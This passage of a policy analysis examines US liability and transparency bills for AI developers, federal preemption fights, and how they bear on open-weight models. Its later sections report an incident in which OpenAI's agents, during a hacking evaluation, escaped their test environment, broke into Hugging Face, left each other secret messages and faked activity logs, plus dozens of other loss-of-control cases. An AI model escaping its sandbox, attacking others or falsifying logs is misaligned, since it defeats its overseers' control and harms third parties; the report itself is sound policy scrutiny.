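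Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). It preferred SB 3261, which requires safety plans and incident reports and makes developers liable when a model seriously harms a child. Law professor Gabriel Weil, who favours stricter liability, called OpenAI's approach "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, also a law professor, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on fault. Courts haven't put AI in that category, but even an ordinary negligence standard would be stricter than SB 3444. The Senate extended the deadline for SB 3444 three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, 2026, *SB3444*).

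Senator Rachel Ventura proposed the opposite. Her SB 3502 would define AI as a product, much like the AI LEAD Act. Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced a similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026). Under Ventura's bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), someone who uses an open-source system without substantially modifying it is not a developer. This would help a small business running an open model but not the people who published it.

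A different clause matters more to publishers. To win a design defect claim, a victim must show that a practical alternative existed, which can be a different "product release", meaning the way people get access to the system. A victim could therefore argue that the developer should have kept the weights private. But the alternative must not significantly impair the product's usefulness to its legitimate users, and people who need to run or modify a model themselves would lose a lot if they could reach it only through a company's servers. A court would therefore have to weigh the risk of releasing the weights against these users' interest in openness.

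The rest of the drafting is poor. Read literally, the text requires a victim to prove careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken promise together, and also that the developer did account for foreseeable misuse. The legislature presumably meant the reverse.

At the April hearing, Bethany Abbate of the Software & Information Industry Association argued that liability for the ideas AI produces would violate the First Amendment. That objection applies to chatbots at least as much as to open weights. It is weaker against a claim that a model helped someone break into a control system, because the harm there doesn't come from the ideas themselves.

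| Bill | Main rule | Open models | Supporters | Opponents | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Developers liable for negligence and for defective systems, including foreseeable misuse | No exemption; several clauses harder on open developers | Encode, child-safety groups, trial lawyers, Bria AI | No open-source campaign widely known | Senate Judiciary Committee |
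| RISE Act (federal) | Immunity for errors in professional use, in exchange for disclosure | Not mentioned; could qualify | Senator Lummis | AI Now Institute | Senate Commerce Committee |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Immunity for catastrophes unless intentional or reckless, in exchange for disclosure | Could qualify if above the threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic, Weil | Returned to Assignments Committee, May 2026 |
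| SB 3502 (Illinois) | Developers liable for defective products | Exempts people who use open systems unmodified | Senator Ventura | Software & Information Industry Association | Senate hearing, April 2026 |

### Was dropping liability the price of quiet?

California came closest to testing whether opposition fades when a bill drops liability. Transformer noted that the report from Newsom's Working Group had no serious discussion of liability. Senator Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. SB 1047 also barred risky releases, so his description of it is slightly imprecise.

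SB 53 dropped both the responsibility for users and the ban on risky releases, so the open-source groups' silence on it doesn't show which of the two had mattered to them. The AI LEAD Act is a better test because it would impose liability without a general limit on releases. It would be harsher on small open developers than SB 1047, but no open-source campaign against it had become widely known by December 2026. That is poor evidence that the groups accept it, because a small nonprofit has little reason to write a letter about a bill that never leaves committee. Their silence on SB 53 is slightly stronger evidence of acceptance, because that bill was about to become law.

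Investors and trade associations changed their arguments more than their positions. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Chamber of Progress warned that liability would stifle small technology companies. A year later, Transformer reported that the industry was complaining, mostly in private, about paperwork, trade secrets and inconsistent state laws. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation had sponsored SB 1047, said that some of them were "never going to be happy". Dropping liability seems to have quieted these critics without winning their consent.

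Legislators also gave up less than it appears. SB 53 leaves ordinary negligence law in place, and Transformer suggests that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care. An open lab that published a safety policy and ignored it would be easier to sue than one that had published nothing. The critics who stayed quiet about SB 53 may not have noticed this, or may not mind being held to their own policies.

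### What a shared rule would need

The most promising rule for both sides would make developers liable for their own carelessness before release, and deployers and modifiers liable for what they do afterwards. It fits Surman's test, and a developer can comply without controlling anyone's copy. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), which introduces a model bill for the states, proposes holding developers liable under existing product liability law. In the bill's text, the Institute argues that frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to design choices, training data, test results and the means of control. This holds for an open model's training data, and often its test results, but not for control after release. A law based on that reasoning should therefore demand less of open developers after release, but not before it.

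The harder question is whether publishing the weights can itself be careless. If the law never treats it as careless, a company could knowingly publish a model that helps people make biological weapons. If the law doesn't address the question, open developers face the uncertainty they complained about in 2024. Legislators could define publishing as careless only when a developer knew, or would have known from reasonable tests, that the model added substantially to what criminals could already do. Those tests would have to include removing the safeguards, since anyone with the weights can do that.

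Several smaller changes to the AI LEAD Act would help. A person who removes safeguards should be responsible for that change even if the licence allowed it. "As is" clauses should remain valid between a publisher and its users, since they don't bind anyone else. Volunteers and universities could be liable only for gross negligence, as food donors are. The law should apply only to models published after it takes effect. Deployers shouldn't pay for an absent developer's mistakes merely because they chose an open model.

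Even this rule might not win over the critics. Mozilla remained deeply concerned about SB 1047 even after legislators softened its liability rules, though that bill also restricted releases. Supporters of strict liability would dislike the rule for being too lenient, because the owners of the flooded factories would still get nothing from a publisher that had tested its model properly and reasonably decided to release it.

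## Did the critics defend the state laws against federal override?

Critics' silence about SB 53 and the RAISE Act is hard to interpret. But since May 2025, Congress and the White House have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws, so many of the same groups have had to decide whether to defend those laws.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing their laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, then reworked the plan to fit the Senate's budget rules. His version made federal broadband money depend on a state's accepting the moratorium.

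On 25 June more than 140 organisations told the Senate that there was "no version of this AI moratorium that makes it acceptable". Mozilla, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Knowledge and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) signed the letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). So did the safety groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, as well as trade unions, musicians and environmental groups. Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance did not sign. The EFF did not sign either, but it had opposed the moratorium on its website in May. Oakland Privacy also opposed it.

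Business groups led the support for federal override. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) wrote to the Senate on 9 June to back the House text, joined by well over a hundred local chambers and trade bodies but no open-source organisation. *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI*, a statement by Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that opposes most AI regulation, also backed the text.

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz had each asked the Trump administration for some kind of federal override, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The AI Alliance, which Meta co-founded, did not sign the Chamber's letter.

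The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. That margin exaggerates how many senators valued state AI laws. A day earlier Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed with Cruz on a compromise that EPIC (2025) opposed. She then proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, later said on the firm's podcast that the budget bill could pass only with Republican votes, so one or two Republican senators were enough to block the moratorium. Once it was blocked, the others had little reason to vote for it.

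### Which laws were they defending?

In their June letter, the organisations wrote mostly about discrimination in hiring and housing, biased decisions in health care, chatbots that harm children, and sexual deepfakes. They mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons in one clause at the end of a list of possible abuses. They didn't name the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature had passed 13 days earlier. SB 53 had no disclosure rules yet.

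In May, the EFF cited Colorado's 2024 law on companies that use AI for important decisions about people. It said it "supports some bills to regulate AI and opposes others", and that stopping the states altogether would favour companies. It also compared the moratorium to attempts to override stronger state privacy laws, and it had long opposed those attempts. In June, EPIC cited laws protecting artists' voices and laws against child sexual abuse material.

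The safety groups wanted to protect laws on frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) warned in June that the moratorium would curb legislation like SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. But when the group celebrated the Senate vote, it wrote mainly about the coalition's concerns, such as children's safety, artists, consumers and transparency in technology (MacKenzie, *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*). By joining a campaign about laws that other groups cared about, safety groups probably gained far more allies than they could have found for the RAISE Act alone.

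### What Andreessen Horowitz wanted instead

Marc Andreessen, a16z's co-founder, was among the executives who supported the moratorium, according to eWeek. McCune was more cautious after the vote. In the a16z podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, he said he wasn't sure the firm would completely agree with a ten-year ban. He wanted Congress to override state rules on AI models and leave other state laws alone.

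On the same podcast, his colleague Matt Perault listed licensing, audits, complicated transparency regimes and disclosure rules triggered by a compute threshold among the ideas that the firm thought would hurt start-ups without protecting anyone. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both have such a threshold, so the firm's objections went well beyond release restrictions.

*A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a16z's later proposal for a federal law, did include a disclosure duty. Developers of base models would have to publish who built the model, when they released it, the period its training data covers, its intended uses, the inputs and outputs it supports, its languages, and its licence or terms of service. Less powerful models would be exempt. SB 53 already requires every frontier developer to publish much of this in a basic transparency report.

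The roadmap omits the rest of SB 53, including the published safety framework, the summaries of risk assessments and the duty to report incidents. Instead, a federal technical office would test models for dangerous capabilities. States could still punish harmful uses of AI and hear claims for damages, but Congress would take the lead on model development. The firm therefore accepted a product label but wanted to displace the state laws that require developers to explain their safety work.

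The US Constitution limits how far one state can burden business in the others. a16z's *The Evidence Gap* also uses open source in its constitutional argument. Its example of a state regulating beyond its borders is a disclosure law that burdens open-source developers elsewhere. Since anyone can download an open-weight model anywhere, its developer can hardly avoid a large state's rules by staying out of that state. But a developer that has written one safety framework for California can mostly reuse it in New York, so complying with a second such law costs little more.

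### The defence bill and the executive order

In November 2025 President Trump and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, backed a new attempt to put a moratorium on state AI laws in the annual defence bill. On 19 November a coalition opposed it in a letter to congressional leaders, Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The EFF sent its own letter opposing an override in the defence bill, a separate bill or an executive order. The attempt lacked support among the senior legislators writing the bill, according to *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press by EPIC's director, Alan Butler.

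The White House was already drafting an order. The law firm note by Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2025), in *Federal Preemption in AI Governance*, reported that the draft apparently named SB 53 as well as Colorado's law. Trump signed the order on 11 December, and LawAI found it extremely similar in substance to the leaked draft. It had four main parts:

- The Attorney General had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
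- States with "onerous" AI laws lost access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- Two White House officials had to draft a federal law replacing state AI laws that conflicted with the order's policy.

By November SB 53 was law, so opposing an override meant defending SB 53, whether or not a group cared about it. That makes the EFF's November letter better evidence than its May post. But in the letter the EFF cited ordinary people's concerns and a few rich companies wanting to set their own rules, which are reasons to oppose nearly any override.

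EPIC mainly disputed the administration's authority. EPIC's Butler argued that a president can't cancel state laws by order, and in July 2026 EPIC made the same argument about the Federal Trade Commission, which had proposed a statement that federal rules could override laws like Colorado's. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker, notice-based law before any court had ruled. EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). So EPIC also cares about what state laws require, but this complaint was about AI systems that make decisions about people.

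In January 2026, opponents of the state laws asked Congress for a temporary override in Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Most signatories were free-market groups, but several opponents of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, such as CCIA and NetChoice, also signed. Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance did not. The letter bases its case on the costs to small businesses and does not mention open source.

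### An alliance about who makes the rules

The table shows what each group did and the reasons it gave.

| Organisation | Federal override | Reasons or examples |
|---|---|---|
| EFF | Opposed the moratorium and the later attempts | States act faster than Congress; Colorado's law |
| EPIC | Opposed the moratorium, the order and the trade commission's statement | Limits of presidential and agency power; laws protecting consumers, artists and children |
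| Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology | Signed against the moratorium | Discrimination, children, deepfakes; weapons in one clause |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Signed against the moratorium | The same, plus frontier-model laws |
| Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance | On neither side's list in June 2025 | None given |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Wanted Congress to override state rules on model development | Costs to start-ups of fifty sets of rules |
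| CCIA | Signed for a temporary override | The same |

Mozilla is much more likely to have signed the letter because it cared about the hundreds of other state laws at stake than because it accepted the RAISE Act. In June 2025 that bill still contained its release ban, a restriction like the one in SB 1047, which Mozilla had asked Governor Newsom not to sign. If the signature showed that Mozilla accepted the state laws the letter would have saved, it would also show that Mozilla accepted this ban. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and only a handful were about frontier models.

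The EFF also defended the states' power to pass AI laws while fighting California's AB 412, the copyright disclosure bill. Opposition to an override reflects which legislature a group trusts more, or how many of the laws it favours would be lost. I don't think it is good evidence of agreement on transparency rules.

Opposing a federal override is weak evidence of tolerance for the state laws, though. A group that saw SB 53 as a serious threat to open models would have had reason to welcome an override, or at least to ask for one limited to frontier laws, as Andreessen Horowitz did. The EFF objected to overrides in any form, with no exception for frontier laws. We lack even this evidence for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance, which neither defended the state laws nor joined the campaigns to remove them.

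### The campaign against Alex Bores

The moratorium's failure led fairly directly to a large political fund. McCune said on the podcast that supporters lost because they were badly organised, and that this was part of why his firm gave money to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates).

In November 2025 the fund chose its first target, Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent more than $8 million to defeat him, more than it had spent on any other race, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. He was the only candidate it had opposed. Transformer thought the fund wanted to make an example of him, as a cryptocurrency fund had done with Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024.

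Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 with about 35% of the vote, against 39% for Micah Lasher. But Lasher had always been the favourite, with support from the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Safety-minded super PACs spent more than $19 million for Bores, over $13 million of it from a network that Anthropic indirectly funds. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him famous. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company involved.

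The result is therefore a poor guide to what voters think of disclosure laws. The spending is better evidence of how strongly the investors felt, but it has several problems as a measure of their opposition to such a law:

- The RAISE Act still contained its release ban when the fund entered the race.
- Bores was also campaigning for mandatory independent testing and a possible kill switch, which go well beyond disclosure, and later for a tax on AI.
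- The fund's other backers included Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which sells mostly closed models.
- Its ads attacked his past job at the data company Palantir and his donors.

Open source had featured more in the earlier campaign against the bill. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, argued in a 2025 memo that the RAISE Act and two other New York bills would restrict open-source development and concentrate power in "big tech", according to Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. A year later Andreessen Horowitz was paying for a campaign with the president of one of the largest AI companies. Perault had said on the podcast that his firm supports large companies when it agrees with them. The firm's position is consistent, but it means the $8 million can't count as open-source opposition. Much of the money may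 have come from people who would have opposed Bores even if no open models existed.

### A narrower override

In 2026 the debate turned to bills that would override only some state laws. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill with a three-year override. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the federal disclosure bill for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

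One section of that bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The bill would leave alone general laws, protections for children, and rules for people who use AI or build it into their products. Those are most of the laws that the 2025 coalition wrote about. Because the section covers only "new" obligations, it may also spare SB 53 and the RAISE Act while blocking states from going further.

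The response to such a bill is a much better test than the moratorium letters, because a group that mainly wanted to protect privacy and consumer laws could accept it, while one that valued the frontier laws would object. There is little evidence so far. Neither the EFF nor Mozilla was known for a campaign over this section by December 2026, and Butler was still arguing more broadly that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts.

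The test may also disappear. On 19 November Trahan proposed to make the section a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text. In December 2026 no federal statute overrode state AI laws, although the executive order remained in place. Democrats were about to take over both houses of Congress.

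Several defenders of the states were willing to leave the subject of SB 53 to the federal government. On 22 November the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope while states kept authority over how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap divides responsibility in a similar way. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would also leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, which reports on a public debate on 1 December. But he plans to bring back a Utah bill requiring safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and he objected to a three-year override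 because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

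## Do the measures that draw least opposition do enough for safety?

The laws that open-source groups did not oppose required fairly little of developers. A safety advocate could argue that this is no coincidence, because a rule that nobody opposes probably doesn't prevent anyone from doing something dangerous.

### The case that disclosure is too weak

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made a version of this argument in a late 2025 paper on why SB 53 would be inadequate as a federal standard. ARI called the law a good first step but listed several things it lacks. Nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The law sets no minimum standard, so a company could say in effect that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant.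 No agency can adjust the rules as the technology changes, and nobody has emergency powers. The law also doesn't require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use.

The last complaint needs a qualification, because a large developer must follow its own safety framework, including any promise in it to act. But SB 53 lets the developer rewrite the framework, even to weaken or abandon such a promise, as long as it publishes and justifies the change within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Future of Life Institute finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

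The usual reply is that disclosure produces the evidence for better rules later. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* makes this case, as does *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Ziosi and twelve co-authors. *Trust but Verify* argues that acting early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed. Because companies know most about their own models, SB 53 lets them design their precautions, requires them to publish what they do, and leaves officials to verify it. Cuéllar, one of the co-authors, helped lead the Working Group behind SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, so the report is partly a defence of his own advice. But it also says that SB 53 should not be the final step, and that California needs to make sure it hears about serious incidents.

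ARI's demands would affect open developers very differently. The table sets each against the objections that critics raised to earlier bills.

| What ARI finds missing | Could an open developer comply? | Who objected to something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks on compliance | Yes, before release | Investors and trade associations |
| Minimum standards | Yes for its own tests; no for its users' behaviour | EFF, AI Alliance, Mozilla and co-signers, on vague terms or promised outcomes |
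| An agency that can change the scope | Yes, but small developers could lose their exemption | Mozilla and co-signers, trade associations |
| Emergency powers | Yes before release; it can't recall copies afterwards | AI Alliance and EFF, on shutdown |
| A duty to reduce known risks after release | Not for copies on other people's machines | All three, on responsibility for users |

Legislators could therefore add outside checks without touching the issues that upset the open-source nonprofits most. The last two demands would be harder to reconcile with open weights. ARI also praised the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed, including its ban on unreasonably risky releases, which the AI Alliance opposed.

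### Which open developers does SB 53 reach?

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no exception for foreign companies, so a Chinese laboratory that trained a model above the computing threshold and offered it to Californians would appear to be covered. Enforcing the law against such a company would be difficult. The fines apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Alibaba, which publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, far exceeds that amount, but a start-up such as Moonshot AI may not. The Attorney General would also need a California court to accept jurisdiction, and might struggle to collect a $1 million fine from a company with few assets in the state.

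The threshold of 10^26 operations probably excludes more open models than geography does. Brookings estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including Meta, but also wrote that no existing model came near the threshold. Those statements conflict, because a company has duties only if it has trained such a model or started to. In January 2026 LawAI knew of two covered companies, OpenAI and xAI. Both sell access to their best models and have published the weights of older or smaller ones. A developer need not publish a transparency report for a model below the threshold, and the statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, only encourages it to report incidents.

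Outsiders can't easily tell whether a large open model exceeds SB 53's threshold of 10^26 training operations. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of text. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so if all of them were active for every token, it would pass the threshold after about 6 trillion tokens. But models of this size usually activate only a small fraction of their parameters at a time. If K3 activated a thirtieth, it would need about 180 trillion tokens, roughly fourteen times the leaked figure for GPT-4. Moonshot could settle the question by publishing the total number of operations it used, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

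A developer can also make a strong small model by training it on the outputs of a larger one. SB 53 doesn't expressly count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total, and New York dropped its separate rule on such models in 2026. So SB 53 might not yet require a report on any open-weight model. If so, the open-source groups conceded very little by not opposing it.

### Did OpenAI have to report the attack on Hugging Face?

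The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of SB 53's reporting duty. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. According to KQED, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside, then moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They apparently guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test.

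IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents exploited two flaws in the system that processes datasets. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking tests, and that other models and datasets were unaffected.

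On 10 August the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection held a hearing titled *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Jonathan Snow, of the state's Office of Emergency Services, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack clearly did not fit three of them.

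Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights is reportable under this heading only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The agents broke into a site that stores many models' weights, but there is no public evidence that they accessed a frontier model's, and they injured nobody. If they had planted a hidden flaw in the weights of an open frontier model, its developer would not have had to report it under this heading until someone got hurt. The text before the September 2025 amendments would have required the developer to report it straight away.

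Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The agents' behaviour matches two parts of the definition of catastrophic risk, because they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and escaped their developer's control. But the definition also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the harm here, which involved five datasets, falls far short of that.

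Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but again nobody was hurt.

The remaining category is deception, which doesn't require an injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the behaviour demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Only this category has an exclusion, and it covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than press accounts suggested. KQED wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local made a similar claim about all incidents. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment. Mission Local reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception that the test was not meant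 to provoke.

The case depends on whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. About 700 agents had joined an unauthorised attack on another company, and a similar attack on a power grid could easily do $1 billion of damage. However, OpenAI had removed the models' usual safeguards, and the agents were trying to get test answers. OpenAI arguably had a duty to report, and Mission Local's account of Snow's testimony does not include his reasons for thinking otherwise.

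It isn't publicly known whether OpenAI filed a report anyway. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED, but those communications may not have included a report. Hugging Face could also have filed one, since members of the public can report incidents. Outsiders can't check because SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law.

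Senator Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, and its reporting rule probably would have. The final bill gave developers 72 hours to report a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. No one had to be injured, though a lawyer could still have disputed whether the risk had increased. The EFF objected in 2024 to an earlier, vaguer definition of such incidents, but the AI Alliance and the group around Mozilla did not mention incident reports in their letters. The strongest push for a narrower reporting duty in SB 53 came from trade associations. Legislators could therefore have kept a broader duty without adding much to the open-source groups' objections.

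A ban on risky releases would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The failures were in the test environment and in the monitoring of the agents. A duty to secure and monitor such tests would apply before release, so developers of open models could meet it as well as developers of closed ones. SB 53 is too weak for this kind of accident, but licensing model releases would not fix that.

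### Enforcement and the first state reports

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. As of December 2026, no penalty under the law was publicly known.

California sued OpenAI under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and filed the suit on 16 November, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The suit accuses the company of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. It also alleges a public nuisance, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. None of the main press accounts mentions a claim under SB 53.

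NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, and the larger figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. In one incident, on 20 September, an agent got out during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours. No court has yet tested the allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

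The gap between 27 and more than 80 is the best evidence for ARI's position. SB 53 was supposed to give officials this kind of information, but they apparently got the number through an investigation. The public learned what happened in July mainly from OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside researchers to whom OpenAI had given access. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and that OpenAI limited their review to 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. A mandatory audit could have had a wider scope.

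The evidence is mixed. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from their internal models, so officials may have known more than the public did.

Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. Counting each of 80 incidents as one violation would bring the total to $400,000, although courts can count violations in other ways. Under SB 53 he could seek up to $1 million for a single failure to report, but only if the incident met the law's definition. The court order he wants, which would change how OpenAI tests its models, matters more than the money. Open developers should probably watch this case more closely than SB 53, because if testing a dangerous model without proper safeguards can be a public nuisance, a future Attorney General could try the same argument against a company that publishes such a model.

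From 1 January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymized, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed. Because so few companies are covered, a detailed description of any incident would identify the developer, so the office may have to be vague. If nobody filed a report on the Hugging Face attack, the yearly report may omit it.

The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due on the same date. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated". But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the department's task as advising on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. That list does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, which caused the trouble in July, though legislators can amend it at any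 time.

### What people asked for after the attack

The clearest change came from OpenAI. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August the company asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, not SB 53 as Engadget wrote. The proposed duty applies on the developer's own premises and does not require control over downloaded copies of a model.

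Hugging Face, the victim, is also one of the best-known defenders of open models. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS that the attack "felt very weird and unprecedented", but he did not call for a law in those remarks. Eight days after disclosing the intrusion, the company signed the open letter in favour of open weights. It had needed open models to analyse the attack, which may well have confirmed its views. By December, none of the EFF, Mozilla, EleutherAI and the AI Alliance had become known for asking California to strengthen SB 53 in response.

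Some lawmakers called for further measures. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Wiener, Alex Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech jointly called on the leading laboratories to negotiate a common pace of development, with independent verification. Wiener did not call for a complete pause, telling Mission Local that the genie was out of the bottle because anyone could already download countless open models. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that at an October hearing on SB 53's results, Bauer-Kahan promised a "comprehensive" package of bills for the next session.

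This partly matches what defenders of disclosure predicted. Because legislators had passed SB 53, they had a law to amend and a hearing at which to question companies about it. But a public accident prompted them to act, and reports made under the law played little visible part.

Anthropic changed its position before the attack. In 2025 it had supported SB 53 partly because it preferred disclosure to technical mandates. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Dario Amodei wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency". He wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the others. The government would block or reverse the release of models that failed. According to Leathley, Anthropic told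 Newsom in October that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so for open developers Amodei's scheme would depend entirely on the test before release, and the regulator would have reason to be stricter with them. The July open letter was written to resist this kind of rule.

### Audits in Illinois and California

Audits are the obvious step between disclosure and release restrictions. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California's SB 53 inspired the Illinois framework. If SB 315 follows SB 53 closely, auditors will mostly check what a developer has promised and done, and an open lab can show them its tests and documents as easily as a closed one. That would change if auditors had to approve a release or vouch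 for what users did afterwards.

The earlier fights suggest who would object to audits. Trade associations and investors attacked the audits in New York's bill, while the 2024 letters from the EFF, the AI Alliance and Mozilla's group did not mention audits. By December 2026, no campaign by those three against SB 315 was widely known. This is weak evidence that nonprofits mind audits less than release restrictions, because the EFF and Mozilla's group had also been quiet about New York's bill when it contained both.

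California's new audit laws are milder. When SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, went through the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July, it proposed a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors. The committee noted that California had not yet required independent audits of AI, and SB 813 did not require them either. McNerney's office describes the signed law as a voluntary framework under which the Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to carry out parts of this work, according to a CalMatters summary.

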